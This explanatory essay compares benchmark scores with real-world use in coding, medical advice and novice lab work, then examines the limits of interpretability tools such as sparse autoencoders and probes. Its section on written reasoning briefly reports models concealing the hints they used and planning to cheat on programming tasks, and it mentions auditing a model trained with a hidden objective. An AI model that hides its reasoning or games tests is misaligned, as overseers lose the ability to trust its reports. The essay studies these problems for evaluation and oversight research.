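METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the model's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Those benchmark results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes, or patches, become part of the software. A patch can pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover. In a March 2026 study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches were for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the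 tests.

The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent. The maintainers' judgement is itself a noisy measure of good code, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34 percent approval would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, but the maintainers would have accepted their patches on only about 21 percent. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to just over 30 percent and narrows the gap from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap is much too large to be due to chance with or without the adjustment, which may be too large or too small because it assumes that maintainers' doubts affect human and AI patches in equal proportion.

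Some patches failed only because of poor style, which a developer could fix quickly, but others didn't solve the problem at all. METR tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. Scores under this standard were still roughly half the test scores.

An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a wider gap on harder work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but none of the patches METR then reviewed by hand was good enough to accept unchanged. The human solutions to these tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The tasks also differed in other ways, and METR's own staff did the reviewing, so the two results don't prove that the gap grows with the size of the task.

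METR's study shows that a score of 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a project could accept 60 percent of the model's solutions to its problems. METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks.

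### Medical advice from a chatbot

When a language model advises a patient, the patient has to know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

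The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Members of the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models directly, and later had language models play the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
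|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Models playing patients and using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95 percent when the models had the whole scenario. One reason was missing information, since the first message left out something important in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

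The second loss occurred when the model mentioned a relevant condition but many people left it out of their answers. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the scenario right. Across scenarios, MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results.

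Chance may explain part of this lack of correlation. If the benchmark questions are evenly spread, there are about 24 per scenario, and a score of 80 percent on 24 questions has a standard error of 8 points. People's results, with 60 responses per model and scenario, have a standard error of about 6 points. Errors this large make any real relationship look weaker, but they can't explain why people's results were so much lower than the models' own.

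Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real people either. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people chose the right response only 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

The models showed they had medical knowledge when they were given the full scenarios, so these results don't make MedQA a bad test of that knowledge. But MedQA scores don't measure whether a patient would describe the right symptoms. The study has a similar limit, because its participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse.

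### Beginners in a laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help people without training to make biological weapons. Models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but these consist of written questions, and laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which made up the core of a procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models.

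Four people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five without them (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large decrease or a large increase in success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with the models and 18.8 percent without. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

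Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The trial is reasonable evidence against very large effects, but it doesn't show that the models made no difference.

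The researchers suggest that the benchmarks overestimate the benefit to beginners because experts write the questions. Unlike experts, beginners may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, and the models often gave wrong details in one of the tasks, but the trial had no group of experts, so it couldn't test the explanation directly. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

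A government that relied on benchmark scores alone might have overestimated how much these models would help beginners. But the trial does not prove that the models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since better models or more practiced users could do better.

### Code written and software released

Coding benchmarks test one step in making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and release the product, so a large gain in writing code may produce a much smaller gain in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this with records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared what each group produced afterwards.

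With the newest tools, which write code on their own, developers' total gain in commits (saved changes to the code) reached 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools produced 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

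They attribute this to human bottlenecks. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, and the estimate for AI and human effort here is 0.25, which is low. In a standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weight on AI's input A and human input H, output is

Y = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1 and A rises by 180 percent to 2.8, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited increase in A would raise output by only 26 percent, because people would still have to do their part. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows how a tool can be extremely good at one step without changing the final output much.

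Demirer and colleagues did not assign the tools at random, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more productive than it is. The extra commits may also be smaller or less useful than the earlier ones. Weaker code, as well as people's slowness, would then explain why releases rose less. Some benefits, such as fixing faults in existing software, also don't require a new product.

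Estimates of the first step vary widely too. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised code contributions by 3.6 percent. The 3.6 percent figure is an average over users and non-users of AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on developers who adopt the tools.

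### Where scores were a good guide

A benchmark can overstate how useful models are and still show correctly which ones are better. In METR's study of maintainers, the five models, from oldest to newest, passed the SWE-bench Verified tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks. Maintainers' acceptance rates also rose over this period, so the benchmark scores showed the direction of progress correctly. METR estimated that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

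Older research on image recognition found a stronger relationship. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and two colleagues at Google compared 16 neural networks on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, and on 12 other sets of images. The networks were trained further on each of the other sets, and their average accuracy on those sets had a correlation of 0.96 with their ImageNet scores. The other sets were also benchmarks, so this is evidence that a score can predict performance on similar tests, but not necessarily performance in use.

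Benchmark scores can also underestimate performance in use. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because it couldn't remember its own reasoning, and a coding model that fails a one-attempt test might succeed after getting a maintainer's comments.

When a model does worse in use than on an exam because of how people interact with it, a harder exam won't close the gap. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might help patients more without knowing any more medicine. The exam is still useful for rejecting models that lack medical knowledge, since asking good questions won't help patients if the chatbot's answers are wrong.

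The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The medical study used models available in 2024 and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Neither study can show how useful current models are. Both do show that high benchmark scores did not ensure useful performance at the time, so a newer model's high score does not by itself establish that the gap has closed.

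Repeating the laboratory trial for every new model would be slow and expensive, but some tests with users are practical. Bean and colleagues collected their responses in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each. A study needs about 170 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 50 percent in how often people name a relevant condition. At the same rate of pay, participant fees would be less than £400 per group.

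## Simplified explanations taken for the workings of a neural network

Benchmarks show what a model does, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how it does it by looking inside the network. They can read every number in it, but a large model has billions, so they usually build a simpler description, such as a list of labelled features, and study that. This description is a proxy for the network's computation, and a researcher who understands the description well may still be wrong about the network.

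The *faithfulness* of an explanation is the degree to which it matches the computation that produced the network's output. An explanation can predict the output correctly without being faithful. A program that prints 5,050 when asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 may have added them one at a time or calculated 100 × 101 / 2. Both explanations predict the right answer for any other sum of this kind, but at most one is faithful. To find out which, if either, someone would have to look at the program's intermediate steps, or change one of them and see what happens to the answer.

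Nobody has a full description of a large network's computation to compare an explanation with, so researchers test explanations in other ways. They check whether the simpler version gives the same outputs as the network, whether its intermediate steps match the network's, and whether changing the network has the effect the explanation predicts. These checks cover only the inputs the researchers tried, so an explanation that passes them may not be faithful on other inputs.

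### Brackets nested deeper than before

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this range directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and at most ten open at once. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

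The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words but here were single brackets. Its attention heads control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Each head compares a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match the query best. These models had two layers with one head each, and their queries and keys had 32 numbers. The first head seemed to help work out the depth, or how many brackets were open, at each point. The second used the depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

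The researchers simplified the second head in several ways and compared the simplified models with the originals. One method, much like PCA, kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones produced a similar gap.

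The original network also did worse on strings that nested more deeply than any in training, getting about 75 percent of the brackets right. A version simplified to eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Another version, in which the attention head could attend only to the single best match, behaved like the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better. Studying a simplified model could therefore lead someone to underestimate or overestimate the network.

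The reason is probably how the researchers chose the directions. In strings that never go past depth ten, the data may hardly vary along a direction that distinguishes depth 11 from depth 13, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation will drop it. The simplified models mostly kept coarser information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. Friedman and colleagues think including deeper strings when choosing the directions might narrow the gap in some cases. This wouldn't always work, because a direction can account for little of the variation and still matter a great deal in rare cases.

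They found a similar gap in larger models that completed computer code. The models were trained on Java functions, and simplified versions matched them less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the models had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in other languages. But Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

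All these models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. The study shows that a simplification can match a network on familiar data and fail on new data, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models. Such failures matter because people often want an explanation to predict what a network will do in untested situations.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

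For large language models, the most common simplification is a list of features. At each layer, the model represents a token by an *activation*, a list of a few thousand numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same number may be high for several unrelated topics. A popular hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. The network can then store many more concepts than an activation has numbers, provided only a few are in use at once.

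A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It first calculates a strength for each feature in a large dictionary, then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the activation, f is the list of strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this total as small as possible:

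‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features to represent activations of 2,304 numbers each in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Between 80 and 320 features were active on a typical token. Nobody can label so many features by hand, so researchers show another language model the passages in which a feature is strongest and ask it for a short description, such as "words expressing kindness".

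The training objective rewards a short and accurate description of the activation x. No term in it measures meaning, or what the network does with x afterwards. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description uses the network's own concepts, but this needs testing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, but one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth kind found 99.9 percent of the directions. A direction counted as found if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means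 perpendicular.

In a more realistic test, some directions were much more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the fourth found 43 percent, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. The near-perfect result in the easier test shows that the method can work, but nobody has a list of a real network's true directions to check the results against.

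### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know how the features at one layer produce those at the next. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding this out. They built a *replacement model* by replacing the parts of the network that process each token separately with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a part's output from its input. They could then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, with arrows showing which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model predicted the next word.

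The replacement model only approximates the original. Run on its own, the largest one the researchers tested in detail chose the same next word as the original about half the time. So when they study a single prompt, they add back, as an error term, the difference between each part's real output and the transcoder's. They also reuse the original's attention patterns. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt.

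The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a part's real output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, so the error term is 3. After a slight change to the prompt, the real output rises to 14 but the transcoder's prediction rises only to 8. Adding the old error term gives 11, which is 3 too low, although the total was exactly right before the change. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from changing features inside the original network and checking that the rest of it responds as the graph predicts, which the Anthropic team did for the cases it published.

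An attribution graph can also mislead someone who reads only the labelled features. The graph includes error terms, which are unexplained influences, and on some prompts they account for much of the result. The graph also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one word rather than another, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. The team acknowledged these limits and reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

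### The part that no feature explains

If a sparse autoencoder's error consists of features it has not yet learned, a bigger dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this idea in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. When the dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's contribution, which should be predictable from the activation with a linear function. They therefore looked for the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to the error x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

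The best matrix accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. This part may well consist largely of missing features, and it shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the rest, which the researchers call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features didn't change. When they trained a separate autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear error reconstructed it less well and had features that were harder to interpret.

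If these trends continue, even a huge dictionary will leave some of each activation unexplained, though this is an extrapolation. Nobody yet knows what the nonlinear part consists of. But when researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction, the network gets worse at predicting the next word, and the nonlinear part contributes to this roughly in proportion to its size.

Engels and colleagues also found that large autoencoders do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Features that explain, for example, 80 percent of the variance on average can therefore still describe some passages poorly. Someone who wants to explain the network's behaviour on a particular passage needs the error for that passage.

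### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

A researcher must choose how many features the dictionary contains. If the features were the network's own basic concepts, a larger dictionary should add missing ones and leave the others unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and tested whether this improved the reconstruction.

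Some features in the larger dictionary, which had 1,536, added something new. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 features had nothing close to it. Other features described the same information as features in the smaller dictionary, and they made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed those similar features. Some of these overlapped with several features in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

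The sparsity penalty can favour merging features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged feature has the smaller penalty. With three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder that has room for nine features may therefore learn all nine combinations, even if the network itself uses only six features, one for each colour and each shape.

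Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first to see whether real features could be split up again. The second autoencoder described 49,152 features with 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing.

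This is good evidence that the list of features depends on a choice the researcher makes, but weaker evidence about the network itself. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts may leave out much of the Einstein feature. A network could also process Einstein as a single item in its later steps even though the Einstein direction resembles a sum of others. The researchers recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That works as long as nobody takes the number of features in one dictionary as the number of concepts in the network.

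### Counting characters along a curve

A list of features can also hide how the features fit together. Many old emails and court rulings have lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a language model has to compute the line's current length, its maximum length, and the length of the next word, all in characters. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to learn to count characters. In one test prompt, the lines held up to 50 characters and the last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so it belonged on a new line.

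In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. In a dictionary of 10 million features, they found ten that track the count so far. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Someone who read only the features' labels would think they were ten separate detectors.

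The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along one twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. The ten features are points spaced along this curve. Usually two neighbouring features are active at once, and their relative strength indicates the count. The features reconstruct the curve closely, so the dictionary preserves the information about the count. But the ten labels don't show that the features lie along a curve, and the model uses the curve's shape.

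To notice that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the line's width, which lies on a similar curve. An attention head does this by rotating one curve so that it lines up with the other at a small offset. A circle is the simplest case. Suppose each extra character moves the count by an angle θ. After a rotation by ε characters' worth of angle, the match between a count i and a width k is

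cos(θ(k − i − ε))

which is greatest when exactly ε characters remain. If the model stored both as numbers along a straight line, the match would be their product, ik, which has no peak near the end of the line. The model uses several heads with different offsets, because one of them alone would respond in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17.

The model stores the character count along a curve, but a more common method, the *linear probe*, could easily suggest a straight line instead. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers that researchers fit to predict something they already know. A probe for the character count had an R² of 0.985 because a weighted sum can predict position along the curve well, even though the curve bends.

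Gurnee and colleagues tested their account by changing the network's activations. When they replaced the activation's position on the curve with the average position for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. Removing the six dimensions altogether made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. These results are stronger evidence than a good reconstruction because they show that the model uses the curve.

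The researchers describe the fragmentation into features as a "complexity tax" on the interpretation, but they also report that the features led them to the curve. They had made little progress when they first studied the behaviour without features, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Having a count as an obvious thing to plot also helped. For a concept like irony, nobody knows what the equivalent of "42 characters" would be, so it is harder to tell whether a group of features belongs to a larger shape.

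### Networks with random weights

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels of an image that most affected a neural network's answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the maps again. Some kinds of map changed completely, as they should, because the network no longer contained anything it had learned. Others, including the popular Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Those maps had been convincing because the edges outline the object, whether or not the network has learned to recognise it.

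*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers gave a language model passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge, from the label alone, whether those words had activated the feature.

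In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in another control, where each word got a new random code every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found that scores could distinguish the two.

Random networks can score well because each word is encoded the same way wherever it appears, and random layers still give different words different activations. An autoencoder can then find a direction for a single word. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to the word "papers", and its label was easy to write and confirm. The score measures whether a label fits a feature, which this one does, but the feature is not evidence that the model learned anything.

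Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how many different words activated each feature. Entropy is higher when a feature responds to more words. In the trained networks, it rose in later layers, and some features responded to many words and still had accurate labels. The random networks mostly had features for one or a few words. So autoencoders find more in trained networks, but the average label score doesn't reflect this. The researchers explicitly say they don't dispute that.

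In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In their main comparison, they required the autoencoder's feature directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version did almost as well as a normal autoencoder, with an average label score of 0.88 compared with 0.90, and explained 79 percent of the variance compared with 85 percent.

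Calling those features random is misleading, because a lot of learning can happen within the limit. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is below the 0.8 that the researchers required to count a direction as found in their artificial data, but far above the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions.

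Two stricter versions are more informative. One fixed the feature directions at random values and learned only when to use them. The other fixed at random which patterns each feature looks for, and learned the directions and the thresholds:

| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Directions fixed at random | Patterns fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
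| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Normal training clearly improves reconstruction and editing, but it makes little or no difference to how well the single best feature detects a concept, such as whether a review is positive. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance. High scores on the detection test are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

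### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

Developers of sparse autoencoders have mostly tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a set of eight tests, and used it to check whether this made autoencoders more useful. Across more than 200 autoencoders, they found that better scores on the usual training measures did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. One design did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping different concepts in separate features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about a separate study, also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks that researchers care about.

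Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were interested in prompts unlike the training examples, where a detector based on meaningful features might be expected to work better than one based on raw activations. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also require much less computation. Partly for this reason, the team announced in 2025 that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

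Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using a wider range of detection problems chosen to be difficult. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Autoencoders also looked promising for spotting flawed datasets and misleading correlations, until the researchers found that simple methods did about as well.

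These results are less surprising given that an autoencoder calculates its features from the activation. The features can't contain information about harmful intent that the activation lacks, and they may lose some. Their only possible advantage is to make the right pattern easier to find. A linear probe is trained directly on the activation and learns from labelled examples which differences matter.

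How well an explanation performs at detection doesn't show whether it is faithful. The probe for character counts was extremely accurate but still suggested the wrong shape. Detection is therefore a sensible test of a detector, but only a rough proxy for how well an explanation describes the network's workings.

In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results by arguing that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher has to think of the concept first and collect examples of it. An autoencoder produces its features without being told what to look for, so a researcher can browse them for something unexpected. The line-break study supports this argument, since the researchers were training probes for the wrong quantities until they used the features to find better ones.

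That is one team's account of one success, however, and simple methods can also be strong competitors at discovery. In another exercise at Anthropic, teams had to uncover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning. Discovering a feature also doesn't establish that it faithfully describes how the network works. A surprising feature, like a cluster in a t-SNE plot, is a hypothesis that must be tested on the network itself.

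### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may mistake this text for a full record of the computation. The text can influence the answer, because the model reads its own words as it goes on, but it can leave out other influences. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39 percent of the time. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, though, so these tests may understate how informative the text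 is on harder problems. When a task takes more steps than the network can manage internally, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see. OpenAI has caught models cheating on programming tasks by reading reasoning in which they planned to cheat. Although a written plan is good evidence of cheating, the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model was honest.

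## Methods for finding and testing what a proxy discards

Cartographers, biologists and AI researchers check their proxies in different ways, but most of their checks fit into one procedure:

1. List the changes to the target that leave the proxy unchanged.
2. Build pairs of targets that agree on the proxy but differ in some way that matters.
3. Map where the distortion is worst.
4. Check whether the part that the proxy leaves out still predicts the target.
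5. Test the proxy at the edges of its range, and on cases where the target is absent.
6. Ask whether the loss would change a decision.

The early steps usually take little work because they need little more than the proxy's formula or program, while the later ones tend to need new data. Someone short of time can start with the decision the proxy informs, since a loss that couldn't change that decision isn't worth measuring.

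### List the changes that leave the proxy unchanged

A proxy's formula often shows which changes don't affect it. Engineers have long judged compressed or noisy pictures by their mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between each pixel and its original value. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, adding 10 to every pixel gives an MSE of 100. Adding 100 to one pixel in every hundred also gives an MSE of 100, but it covers the picture in bright specks instead of making it slightly lighter. MSE depends only on the sizes of the errors, so moving the errors around the picture doesn't change it.

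If the formula is too complicated to read this way, calculus can find the small changes that have almost no effect on it. The gradient ∇f lists how fast the proxy f changes with each number in the target. A small change δ alters the proxy by about ∇f·δ, which is found by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. If this sum is zero, the proxy barely changes. For a picture with a million pixels, ∇f·δ = 0 is one equation with a million unknowns, which leaves 999,999 independent directions of change.

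To change the target in a chosen direction g without changing the proxy, one subtracts the part of g that lies along the gradient:

δ = g − (g·∇f / ∇f·∇f) ∇f

Suppose the proxy is the average of two marks, so ∇f = (½, ½), and we want to raise the first mark, so g = (1, 0). Then g·∇f and ∇f·∇f are both ½, their ratio is 1, and δ = (½, −½). This raises the first mark by half a point and lowers the second by the same amount.

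Most changes on such a list are harmless. Nearly all of the 999,999 directions, for example, would look like faint noise to a viewer. The list also covers only what someone has recorded, so a list of every pattern of right and wrong answers does not show whether the pupil copied.

### Build pairs that agree on the proxy

A pair of targets with the same proxy value and different answers to the user's question proves that the proxy can't answer that question alone. Anscombe's quartet is an early example, but he never explained how he made it. In 2016 the journalist Alberto Cairo published the Datasaurus, a dataset with unremarkable summary statistics whose scatterplot is a picture of a dinosaur. Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, then wrote a program that turns one dataset into another of a chosen shape, such as a star, while keeping both means, both standard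 deviations and the correlation the same to two decimal places. It repeats three operations:

1. Move one or more points a small distance in a random direction.
2. Accept the move if it brings the points closer, on average, to the chosen shape. Otherwise accept it only with a small probability, called the temperature.
3. Recalculate the five statistics and undo the move if any of them has changed in the second decimal place.

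The temperature falls from 0.4 to 0.01 over the run. Accepting some bad moves early on helps the program avoid getting stuck in an arrangement that no small move can improve. The moves are small enough that more than 95 percent of them leave the statistics unchanged at this precision. One example with 182 points took 200,000 rounds, about ten minutes on a laptop. As in Anscombe's quartet, many different arrangements of the points share the same five statistics.

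Another of Matejka and Fitzmaurice's examples is closer than the dinosaur to a mistake people make with real data. They built two datasets with the same overall correlation of 0.81. In one, the points form a single rising cloud. In the other, they form several groups, and within each group y decreases as x increases. An analyst who used the overall correlation to judge how x and y are related within those groups would get the wrong sign.

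The program doesn't always succeed. When Matejka and Fitzmaurice tried to turn strongly correlated points into a star, the result was poor. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no such pair exists.

### Let two proxies choose the test

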